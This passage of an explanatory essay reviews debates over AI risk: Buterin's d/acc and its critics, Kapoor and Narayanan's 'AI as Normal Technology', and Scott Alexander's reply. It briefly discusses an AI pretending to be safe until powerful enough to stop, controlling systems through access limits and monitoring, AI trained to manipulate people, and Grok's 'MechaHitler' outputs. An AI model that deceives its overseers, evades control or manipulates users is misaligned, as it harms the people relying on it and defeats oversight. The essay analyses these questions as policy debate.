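The cryptographer and computer scientist Wei Dai accepted Buterin's framework but doubted that AI would favour defence. As Wiblin summarized the argument, advanced AI will speed up research in every direction at once, and a single field that strongly favours attack could cause extinction, however well the others turn out.

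Suppose, for illustration, that AI opens up twenty fields of research, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of producing an attack that nothing can stop. The chance that none produces such an attack is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. Real fields are not independent, and nobody knows the true figure for any of them. But the more fields AI opens, the less reassuring it is that most of them favour defence.

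Buterin replied that strength in one field can make up for weakness in another. For example, cannons made castles useless, but it is not clear that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. He added that the most advanced technology might favour defence quite well, but that sudden jumps on the way there tempt people to attack before everyone else catches up. He admitted that he did not know how much room for error the transition allows.

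The historical comparison works for wars in which the loser survives to rebuild. Dai was worried about an attack that ends everything, and strong defences elsewhere don't make up for failing to block it. Some of Buterin's proposals would block such an attack. He pointed out that secure computers would rule out every scenario in which a superintelligence wins by hacking. Secure computers would still leave other routes to disaster open.

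Wiblin suggested that defence may be especially hard in biology. When AI finds a flaw in software, the owner can rewrite the code, often at once. Nobody can rewrite the human body to remove a flaw, so doctors have to work indirectly through vaccines and the immune system. AI might therefore be neutral or even good for defence in computing and still favour attackers in biology.

Buterin's first answer was to put protective machines between people and the world. Some cryptocurrency wallets already simulate a transaction before the user approves it and warn about unfamiliar recipients, and he wanted AI to extend this to everything people do online. Wiblin accepted this approach for information but not for germs. Buterin replied that attackers and defenders could both make sudden advances there. A modified version of a known virus is fairly easy to detect because existing tests already look for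 something similar, but a newly designed virus is much harder to catch. Good air filtering might limit how far any airborne disease could spread. The only defence he suggested against advanced nanotechnology was uploading people's minds and keeping backups.

Dai also had doubts about the other words that the "d" stands for. He argued that manipulating a person is a fairly simple goal to train an AI towards, and that protecting someone from manipulation is much harder to teach. He also expected copies of one AI to coordinate so easily that they could run far larger parts of the economy than any company does today, which would work against decentralization.

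Buterin proposed countering manipulation with a personal AI that acts for its user like a defence lawyer. He argued that its makers' income would need to depend on users' long-term satisfaction, because the makers of ordinary applications often profit by exploiting people. That arrangement gives somebody a motive to build the AI, but Dai asked whether anyone knows how to train it to tell manipulation from honest persuasion, and Buterin did not say.

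### Open models and the balance of power

Doom-leaning critics worry that widely available AI gives dangerous abilities to anyone who wants them. Wiblin told Buterin that most people on his side of the debate had never wanted central control but had reluctantly concluded that a world of many independent AIs would be unstable and lead to massive misuse.

Buterin proposed that governments regulate the largest systems and exempt any model that runs on ordinary consumer hardware. He argued that this would keep most of the benefits of openness, since privacy, reliability and freedom to modify a model matter mainly to people who can run it themselves. Officials he had met in London liked the idea of basing rules on scale. He did not expect the proposal to satisfy frontier companies, which would want their largest models exempted too.

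The exemption is an adequate answer to critics as long as small models stay fairly harmless. Buterin himself expected that to change, telling Wiblin that eventually even a laptop could run a superintelligence. An exemption based on hardware therefore protects open development now but becomes more dangerous as efficiency improves.

His other argument for openness is that it stops any one group from getting too far ahead. In the same interview he explained why that might fail. If all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead. But if more capable AIs improve at a faster rate, the gap widens. In a simple model where growth is proportional to the square of current ability, a 10 percent lead becomes eleven to one by the time the weaker AI has improved tenfold.

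Nobody knows whether AI progress follows such a curve. If it does, open release could give attackers new tools without preserving the balance of power. Buterin's 2025 defence of open models works only if the AIs behind the leader can keep up.

### Five years instead of fifty

Buterin told Wiblin that he had mainly heard two general criticisms of d/acc. One was that nobody would pay for it. The other was that a long list of defensive projects makes sense if superintelligence is fifty years away but very little if it is five.

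He replied that he gave some probability to five years, some to fifty and some to five hundred, so it was worth preparing for all of them. He added that people who want to delay AI need to know what they would use the time for, and that building defensive technology is an answer. The second point is good, but it depends on somebody else arranging the delay. His confidence also rested partly on a feeling that AI had advanced less between early 2023 and early 2024 than in the year before, which was a poor guide to progress in the years that followed.

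His more ambitious answer was to merge people with machines. Wiblin thought brain-computer interfaces would arrive well after dangerous AI, and he doubted that a merged mind could compete. He argued that competition would reward whoever dropped the human part, because it would slow the machine down, just as a living bird would slow down an aeroplane built around it.

Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, unlike intelligence. Much of human intelligence evolved for dealing with other people, and developers already build AI from enormous amounts of human writing and video, so the human part of a merged mind may contribute something useful. He conceded that this might hold only in the short term, and that competition might eventually select against consciousness. Wiblin's objection about timing is harder to answer. Even if merged minds could compete, they would need to exist before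 the rival machines did.

Buterin changed his position on the pace of AI. In 2024 he was open to slowing particular sectors but did not commit to it. His liability and pause proposals of January 2025 answer the objection in principle. Many critics with short timelines would still say he waits too long, because the pause is his last resort and he had himself asked Wiblin whether there would be any clear warning before the decisive moment.

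### The accelerationist objections

Wiblin was surprised that the strongest resistance had not come from e/acc. He would have expected accelerationists, who think society already blocks too much, to argue that although some technologies must be better than others, anyone who can make progress on one should take the chance. They might add that a philosophy of choosing carefully gives opponents a permanent excuse to say researchers should be working on something else.

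Buterin thought this was fair and said that safety advocates could make the opposite complaint, that accelerationists would carry on as before and call their products defensive. He had seen this happen in Ethereum. When he published an essay recommending a goal, people changed perhaps 10 percent of what they were doing and relabeled the rest as part of his vision. He concluded that good ideas need "teeth", in the hands of people who care more about the goal than the profit. He said the same is true of any ideology.

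If d/acc needs enforcement, as any ideology might, somebody has to decide what counts as defence. This revives an older accelerationist objection from Jezos and bayeslord, who argued that no regulator understands society well enough to steer it. Buterin answers that most of these choices can be voluntary. Engineers and founders decide what to work on partly for reasons other than money, so a philosophy can influence them without changing the law. Many separate funders backing different defences would also preserve the variety that e/acc values.

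That works for a charity that pays for air filters. It works less well for liability, where courts have to decide who caused a harm, and it doesn't work for a hardware pause, which needs a few people to decide for everyone.

Accelerationists also suspect that caution is central control under another name, and Buterin largely agrees. He told Wiblin that a product just short of a superintelligence that kills everyone would be worth trillions of dollars, or might let a country take over the world. Stopping companies and governments from building it would therefore take an extremely powerful institution, and people would try to capture that institution for other purposes, such as banning genetic enhancement of human intelligence or holding back technology in general.

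He hoped to reduce the danger by keeping the mandate small. He argued that the United Nations won wide acceptance partly because its founders made it weak, and that controls on nuclear weapons lasted because they applied only to nuclear weapons. He warned against using AI safety to settle cultural disputes, and mentioned the controversy over Google's Gemini, which had depicted German soldiers of 1943 as ethnically diverse. He also praised the British government for learning to evaluate models before regulating them, arguing that premature rules look like a false alarm and make enemies.

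These limits are sensible, but Buterin admitted that AI lacks the clear boundary that made nuclear controls possible. Inspectors can recognize enriched uranium, but there is no agreed test for when a useful model becomes dangerous. Without one, a narrow mandate could expand as accelerationists fear.

Buterin's hardware proposal is the hardest for him to defend to accelerationists. They can say that any limit on computing power is a pause, and Buterin himself calls his a "soft pause". The all-or-nothing design stops a government from shutting down its rivals while continuing its own work. But it doesn't prevent pressure to extend a justified pause, and his warning about captured institutions also applies to the bodies that would control the switch.

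### The debate with Verdon

Buterin and Verdon discussed their differences at length in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast released on 25 March and rebroadcast in April by a16z, the firm that Andreessen runs. Eddy Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of a16z's cryptocurrency arm, and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, also took part. By then Verdon was running his own company, Extropic.

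The hosts presented e/acc as the view that progress is the only path forward, and d/acc as the view that acceleration without care risks a loss of control. They framed the main question as whether anyone can steer acceleration. This is more basic than the question of who should choose, because if technological growth follows from physics, as Verdon and his co-founder argued in 2022, no one could redirect it for long, and careful people would give others the advantage.

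Buterin's strongest reply to that view is the pair of examples in his 2023 essay, the ozone treaty and cheap solar power. Nielsen adds leaded fuel, asbestos and the pesticide DDT, and concludes that people are good at giving up dangerous technologies even when large industries depend on them. These cases refute the claim that nobody can ever steer technology, but they don't show that anyone can steer AI, which offers its developers much larger rewards than leaded fuel or asbestos did.

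Buterin and Verdon spent more than twenty of the episode's 98 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilization, and about eighteen on open source, open hardware and AI that runs locally, where their published views are closest. The part headed "Should AI be slowed down?" lasted about eight minutes, although Buterin's hardware proposal and Verdon's movement conflict most plainly on that question.

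### Criticism from outside the camps

Nielsen's main practical objection was that companies supply too little safety, because it is often a public good that people benefit from whether or not they pay. Buterin had said the pursuit of profit would not lead to the right technologies, but had not explained how to change the market so that it would. Nielsen's example was the Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thought the world would be better off in the long run if the makers had earned ten times as much.

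Andreessen used the same kind of fact, the small share that innovators keep, to argue that markets are generous to everyone else, whereas for Nielsen it helps to explain why the most valuable defences don't get built. Buterin accepted the criticism when he spoke to Wiblin, and asked what the word "should" could achieve among investors who want returns and governments that want votes in the short term. His later scheme for rewarding projects that jurors judge valuable is a partial answer, because it covers how to divide the money but not where most of it will come from.

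Nielsen also doubted that anyone could reliably sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones. Many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. Withholding a vaccine can kill people, but nobody would call the vaccine a weapon for that reason. He thought it was often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though that can be tricky too. Buterin had conceded that there would be hard cases. These matter far more to an official who has to write the definition into a law or a grant than to someone choosing a career.

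Nielsen's third concern was that d/acc, like e/acc and effective altruism, leaves power with the people who make the tools. Open-source software is meant to prevent this by letting anyone change the code, but very few people are able to rewrite their own web browser, so most have to accept what they get. This is a serious problem for d/acc because it promises decentralization. An AI that edits software on request might give users back some control, but Nielsen expected the gain to be modest because even specifying what one wants takes skill.

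Unchained criticized d/acc as a rebranding of the Ethereum community's left-wing libertarianism. This is plausible, because Buterin's examples draw heavily on cryptography and self-governing groups. But an idea's origin does not make it wrong, and the site mostly approved of those politics. It saw effective altruism and e/acc as two branches of one authoritarian Silicon Valley ideology, and considered Buterin more nuanced than either.

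The d/acc research group runs a project called Critical d/acc, which criticises the concepts behind the philosophy in the hope of strengthening them.

### After the proposals became concrete

The published responses don't show more hostility after Buterin moved from a general philosophy to proposing liability and a pause button. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, recorded his 2025 essay for its students and described it as a middle path between unchecked acceleration and authoritarian control. On the other side, Andreessen's firm invited him to debate Verdon more than a year after he proposed the pause, and published another long conversation with Buterin and colleagues in May 2026.

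None of this is strong evidence of goodwill. Podcasts often invite people their hosts disagree with, and a firm that invests heavily in cryptocurrency has reasons to stay on good terms with a co-founder of Ethereum. Lazzarin also appeared in an a16z episode called *The Case Against an AI Pause*, so at least one participant in the debate was willing to oppose a pause in public. But opposing a pause doesn't imply hostility to Buterin, and nobody appears to have compared the tone of the replies before and after January 2025.

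The praise from 2023 doesn't settle the matter either, because the essay Andreessen reposted didn't propose a pause button. In early 2024, Buterin told Wiblin that his role as a kind of diplomat left him feeling "ideologically homeless", since groups he had thought of as his own kept turning out to disagree with him about something. But both camps were still praising the essay then, and he had not yet proposed any limit on hardware.

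## What does "AI as normal technology" claim?

Buterin plans for superintelligence, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton, dispute the forecast of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, on 15 April 2025, coincidentally two weeks after *AI 2027* came out.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses the word "normal" in contrast to utopian and dystopian accounts that treat AI as something like a separate species. Its thesis is a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. The paper argues that people can and should stay in control of AI, as they do with other tools, and that this won't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

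Someone could accept the description of current AI and still expect AI to be very different in ten years, so the prescription depends heavily on the prediction. "AI as Normal Technology" presents that prediction as a median expectation, without probabilities. It also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it needs its own analysis. That is a large omission if Buterin is right that armed forces are the most likely source of a catastrophe.

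### From a new method to a changed economy

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which people often conflate. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, while diffusion often also requires changes to organizations, customs and laws. In a World Bank conference talk of the same title, Narayanan presented these as successive stages, each with limits on its speed.

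| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Trials with working professionals | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
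| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

Kapoor and Narayanan are most tentative about the first stage. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but new ideas may not arrive at the same rate. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades. But Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusion doesn't depend on this point, because they think the effects of AI would be gradual even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

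At the second stage, good test results may not lead to a useful product. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but answering exam questions is not a lawyer's job. Tests favour tasks with clear right answers, while the tasks whose automation would change the profession most, such as preparing a legal filing, require judgment.

Making AI reliable also takes time. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because a car, unlike a chess program, can kill people while it learns. Much of what organizations know is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this kind of learning in each sector.

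The essay takes its figures on early use from a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about a quarter more productive.

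Electricity is the precedent for the last stage. The economic historian Paul David found that for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from just switching power sources. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant organizing, hiring and training workers differently.

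A made-up example shows why "AI as Normal Technology" gives so little weight to the speed of invention. Suppose a new method takes two years to develop, a good product three more, early use five and adaptation twenty, for a total of thirty years. Making the first stage ten times faster saves less than two years. If AI also halved each of the later stages, the total would fall to about fourteen years. The important disagreement is therefore over whether AI can speed up the later stages, where the paper argues that the main obstacles are human habits, institutions and laws.

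They also doubt that a single wave of automation could make human labour unnecessary. When machines take over a task, its cost and economic value usually fall, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. Narayanan's example is radiology. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, yet forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades.

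### A hospital case

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes hospital record systems, built a tool to warn doctors which patients were developing it. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

One cause was a mistake in the training data, which included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors do this when they suspect sepsis, so in testing the model could do well partly by picking up a diagnosis a doctor had already made, which is too late for an early warning. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests.

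The case is good evidence that a model can pass its tests and still fail as a product. It is weaker evidence that safety concerns slow adoption, because many hospitals were already using the tool when outside researchers exposed its faults. The authors have better support for that claim in a review they did with colleagues. It covered about fifty uses of software to predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

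### Power and intelligence

Arguments about superintelligence often place species on a scale of intelligence, with AI eventually far above humans. Kapoor and Narayanan object that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species on a single scale. They think the property that matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically very similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate, and Kapoor and Narayanan see AI as another such tool.

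This is why "AI as Normal Technology" calls superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people working with AI, since people can use whatever the machine is good at. They concede that chess is an exception, because a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program. But chess rewards rapid calculation, and they think few important tasks reward it as much. In his talk, Narayanan contrasted chess with medical research, which is limited by what people know. A faster thinker would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial.

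Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. MIRI compares AI with people, while Kapoor and Narayanan compare it with people who have AI on their side. The second comparison is sensible for predicting whether human workers will still be useful, but for safety it assumes that the AI on the human side is cooperative, which the doom-leaning camp doubts. Even if the charge of incoherence is correct, an uncooperative system could still be dangerous, so Kapoor and Narayanan need a separate argument about control.

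### Staying in control

Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the doom-leaning camp that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. For humans to lose control, capable systems would also have to gain a great deal of power and then use it against human interests. The doom-leaning camp expects AI to gain that power and hopes alignment will prevent it from using the power against us. Kapoor and Narayanan want to prevent AI from gaining that power in the first place. Organizations can limit what a system has access to, monitor its behavior and make sure it fails safely, as engineers do with other hazardous machinery.

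"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them, just as factory work changed from manual labour to running machines. It doesn't recommend that a person approve every decision an AI system makes, because that would remove most of the benefit of automation.

Companies have a commercial reason to cooperate, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit after safety failures. "AI as Normal Technology" gives social media as a counterexample, because its social harms are hard to trace to one company's algorithm, and so neither the market nor regulators did much about them. The paper calls for regulation to fill such gaps and predicts that some uses of AI will resemble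 cars and others will resemble social media.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. An asteroid posed a similar risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more measurements settled the matter. The paper also calls it implausible that a system would destroy the world by taking an instruction too literally, because such a system would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

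MIRI's harder case is a system that pretends to be safe until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. Kapoor and Narayanan treat this deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can look for it by examining a system's internals and using other AI systems. These methods give some reason for hope, but don't show that detection will keep up as systems improve.

### Predictions that could fail

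The broadest prediction in "AI as Normal Technology" is that AI's transformative effects will take decades. A few years without sudden upheaval would not be enough to confirm this, though upheaval in that time could refute it.

"AI as Normal Technology" also makes two narrower predictions about AI's abilities. The authors expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

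The forecasting prediction relies on irreducible error, the error that remains even when a forecaster knows everything anyone can find out. Suppose that, given all that information, a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. A common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and scores 0.21 on average, while someone who says 65 percent scores 0.2125. If human teams are already that close to the limit, extra intelligence can barely improve on their forecasts. Better polling would lower the limit, but "AI as Normal Technology" expects that skilled people could use the new data too.

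"AI as Normal Technology" argues that existing tests of AI persuasion put too little at stake for participants. In one study of dangerous capabilities, the most that anyone gave up was a £20 bonus, which went to charity, and people often donate to charity without being manipulated. Success in such a test is therefore weak evidence that AI could talk someone into a seriously harmful act.

Both predictions need more precise terms before anyone can score them. "AI as Normal Technology" admits that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for human weaknesses such as impatience or poor calibration. The tools the human team may use also matter, because a team that could copy an AI's forecast would never fall behind.

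### Policy under disagreement

Kapoor and Narayanan think some defences against superintelligence would worsen the problems of ordinary AI. Letting only a few closely watched organizations hold powerful AI may be reasonable if superintelligence is coming. But if AI is normal, the main danger comes from people using it for their own ends, and concentrating control gives some of those people more power. In that case, Kapoor and Narayanan would worry less about extinction than about inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and job losses in particular occupations. Industry critics have similar concerns, but Kapoor and Narayanan also try to answer the extinction argument.

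"AI as Normal Technology" rejects basing policy on the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would cause. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can calculate odds from a known deck, but neither method works for an AI catastrophe. The paper adds that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This demand for justification is fair, but applied strictly it would also rule out precautions against a real danger if the evidence for it arrived late.

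Their first recommendation is to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself. Governments could fund research into how criminals use AI, require companies to report harmful incidents, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.

"AI as Normal Technology" mainly recommends resilience. Most of the measures it lists would help whatever happens with AI. These include early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government and support for software developers who use AI to find flaws in their own code. The paper admits that other measures, such as releasing models openly and spreading authority among several regulators, could make a superintelligence harder to control. It recommends pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

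"AI as Normal Technology" opposes what it calls nonproliferation, which includes licences for building powerful AI and bans on open models. It argues that the knowledge needed to build such systems is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. It adds that if only a few models remained, one flaw could affect every product that relied on them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

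Much of this resembles d/acc, but Buterin keeps a hardware pause in reserve, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe no comparable emergency measure.

"AI as Normal Technology" supports regulation that makes AI easier to adopt, similar to the 2000 law that helped online commerce grow by making electronic signatures valid in the United States. The paper also suggests taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

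### The September 2025 guide

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, tried to correct several misreadings. They do not use "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. Most observers had not expected AI companions to become popular, or some people to develop delusions while talking to flattering chatbots, and the AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted had not happened. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that they had wanted to signal an alternative to the superintelligence view.

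The thesis does not depend on AI progress stalling. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people, but the authors told these new readers that they might have misunderstood it. The authors expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a breakthrough shouldn't count against the thesis any more than GPT-5 should count for it. They distinguish deployment, which can now reach hundreds of millions of people at once, from diffusion. For example, almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day.

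This makes the thesis harder to test. The authors say it seems almost tautological to many readers who share their assumptions. If neither weak nor strong models count as evidence, the evidence has to come from the later stages, where a rapid change in how companies and public bodies work would count against the thesis. The authors partly accept this and say their claims about barriers will come under much more strain once AI agents can do transformative work in the real world.

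Narayanan and Kapoor also explained that they had said so little about recursive self-improvement because they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence. In their view, an AI system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong" if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Scott Alexander, who replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, sees recursive self-improvement as the main disagreement, though Narayanan and Kapoor thought he had mostly talked past them.

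The guide also separates the economic argument, that better AI won't remove the barriers to adoption, from the safety argument, that people can control AI without solving alignment. A reader can consistently accept one and reject the other.

### Revisions in 2026

That distinction became important in May 2026, after the journalist Derek Thompson discussed Kapoor and Narayanan's work in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), which asked whether AI is normal. According to their summary, Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought the dangers justified extraordinary government action.

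They replied that they had never relied on slow diffusion to prevent misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organization to adapt. In their view, safety from misuse depends on the offence-defence balance and on resilience. They conceded that AI might upset this balance in cyberattacks and put hospitals, schools and power grids at real risk. They did not expect the transition to be smooth by default.

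They did not rule out every restriction. They thought voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they called export controls on chips a modest measure that reasonable people can disagree about. This is milder than the 2025 essay, which opposes such controls as a nonproliferation policy. They still objected to broad limits on what companies can release. Open models were at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions could gain only that much time.

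Resilience has the same weakness that critics found in d/acc, because governments have to pay for protection in advance. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments' record on resilience is underwhelming. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they don't think the American government is good at this. They warn that policymakers who fail to invest may end up forced into more burdensome and less effective measures.

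They had also adjusted their view of testing. In 2025 they mostly argued that benchmarks exaggerate progress. In April 2026, with 15 colleagues, they wrote that benchmarks can also understate it, for example when an agent fails only because a CAPTCHA blocks it. Their group therefore tested an AI agent on a real task, building a simple iPhone app and getting it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded after two errors, one of which needed human help. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went to building and submitting the app. This suggests that turning a method into a product can be cheap for simple software, though the group had chosen an easy app and was mainly testing whether the agent could get through the submission process.

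Narayanan was still defending the central claim in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). The next month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. They now describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defences centred on resilience, and call for "dramatic institutional change".

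They also want evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they had written that the field was nowhere close to it.

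## What do those who expect superintelligence object to in "AI as normal technology"?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, considers recursive self-improvement the event that matters most. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it remote in 2025, but the group expects it within 2 to 10 years and thinks it will make arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. A few months after "AI as Normal Technology" appeared, the group published the fullest reply to it, written by Scott Alexander. He disputes six of the essay's claims, and most of his objections would still matter if self-improvement never happened.

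| Claim in dispute | Alexander's premise | His conclusion | Does it need recursive self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will spread slowly | The boldest users set the pace, and they already rely on AI | Cautious institutions won't hold back its effects | Only for the part about AI companies |
| Outside limits slow AI down | The limits reflect how much data today's AI needs | AI that learns from less data will pass them | Partly |
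| AI won't far exceed human ability | The best human performance keeps rising | Today's best performance is no ceiling | No |
| Control is enough without alignment | Control works on systems near human level | It will fail against much stronger ones | Mostly, as his main reason to expect such systems |
| Catastrophic misalignment is "speculative" | Estimates of other grave risks are subjective too | Governments can't set the risk aside on that ground | No |
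| Later AI is too remote to plan for | People often regret ignoring slow problems | Preparation makes sense even decades ahead | No |

### The boldest users

Kapoor and Narayanan used criminal-risk scores and a hospital's sepsis warning tool to argue that safety concerns delay AI. Alexander thinks these examples belong to the 2010s. A hospital that wanted such a tool needed meetings, a large budget, technicians and training sessions, so even the boldest hospital moved carefully. Now a doctor can simply type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask for feedback. Alexander, himself a doctor, reports that he and a growing number of colleagues do this to catch anything they have missed. He thinks language models are so general, and so like a human assistant, that people can fit them into their work without waiting for an institution to decide.

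He also doubts that fear of mistakes restrains companies. Two days before he began writing, an update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler" and post violent sexual fantasies about X's chief executive. The company briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

The Grok episode shows that a company will release a badly tested system to a huge audience. It is weaker evidence about the high-stakes decisions that Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind, and they had already conceded that some uses of AI would resemble social media. Alexander's better example is the American tariffs of April 2025, which matched a formula that four popular chatbots gave when people asked how to set tariffs. The government denied using AI, so it remains a suspicion that officials relied on a chatbot. If they did, one official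 with a chatbot affected world trade without any slow process of adoption.

Alexander focuses on three groups of users: AI companies, governments and armed forces. He cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had also just signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies, a step that *AI 2027* had placed in late 2026. AI companies matter most to his argument because they face little regulation and know their own tools well. He thinks that if they used AI to build superintelligence, they could then use the superintelligence to clear obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

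Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better design can't remove outside obstacles. This holds for a drug trial, but less clearly for the rules about which trials a company must run, since people can change those rules and a persuasive system might influence them. This part of the objection depends on both self-improvement and AI's ability to persuade, and neither side could point to much evidence about what a superintelligence would achieve.

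### What the surveys measured

As evidence from ordinary workplaces, Alexander cited figures from 2024. He wrote that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, that AI use among lawyers had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year, and that 62 percent of programmers already used AI to help them code.

The 76 percent figure for doctors is the least reliable. According to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024), it came from a poll of just over 100 physicians, all of whom had to be users of general-purpose chatbots already to take part. The poll therefore doesn't measure what share of all doctors use them. If a third of doctors used chatbots, 76 percent of that third would be about a quarter of the profession. Nearly all the respondents also said they checked the answers in some way.

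Narayanan and Kapoor prefer an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,200 doctors, which Henry (2025) describes in detail in *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*. In 2024, 66 percent of the doctors used AI for something, up from 38 percent the year before, but only 12 percent used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 11 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the diagnostic use to asking a chatbot for a second opinion, and they think it is sensible because even an unreliable tool can catch errors. They add that malpractice law and professional codes discourage doctors from letting AI make the decision.

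However, they had picked one of the slowest-growing uses. The share of doctors who used AI to summarize medical research more than doubled in the same year, from 6 to 13 percent. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that this share had reached 39 percent by the 2026 survey, while assisted diagnosis had reached 17 percent. Doctors took up AI quickly for reading and more slowly for diagnosis, which partly supports each side.

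Alexander's remark that 60 percent of a profession had adopted AI in a single year claims more than the evidence supports. He took the lawyers' figure from LawNext's *AI adoption by legal professionals jumps from 19% to 79%* (2024), but it came originally from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms. In Clio's *Highlights from the Legal Trends Report*, the 79 percent covers anyone using AI "in some capacity", and only 25 percent had adopted it widely or universally. Some of the jump may also come from counting different things, since Clio describes the 19 percent as a share of law firms and the 79 percent as a share of legal professionals. In response to a narrower survey question, reported in the ABA Journal's *Legal Industry Report 2025* (2025), 31 percent said they had personally used generative AI at work.

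His figure for programmers comes from a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for software developers. Our World in Data warns that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey, so the respondents may not represent all developers. Alexander also mentioned a study that found AI made programmers less productive. He joked that this helped his case, because if a harmful tool spreads so fast, a useful one will spread faster. The study helps Narayanan and Kapoor's case at least as much, because it means the number of users is a poor measure of what AI is achieving.

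Their own figure for daily use of "thinking" models, under 1 percent of ChatGPT's users, also needs correcting. Sam Altman, quoted by Willison (2025), gave that figure only for people with free accounts and put the share among subscribers to the paid Plus plan at 7 percent. He said that within days of the release of GPT-5, which chooses between models automatically, the shares had risen to 7 percent of free users and 24 percent of Plus subscribers.

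Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged the rise and saw it as a success for product design. It does fit their distinction between methods and products. But the obstacle had lasted nearly a year and mostly disappeared once the company changed a menu. Some barriers to adoption may be much easier to remove than the forty years electrification took would suggest.

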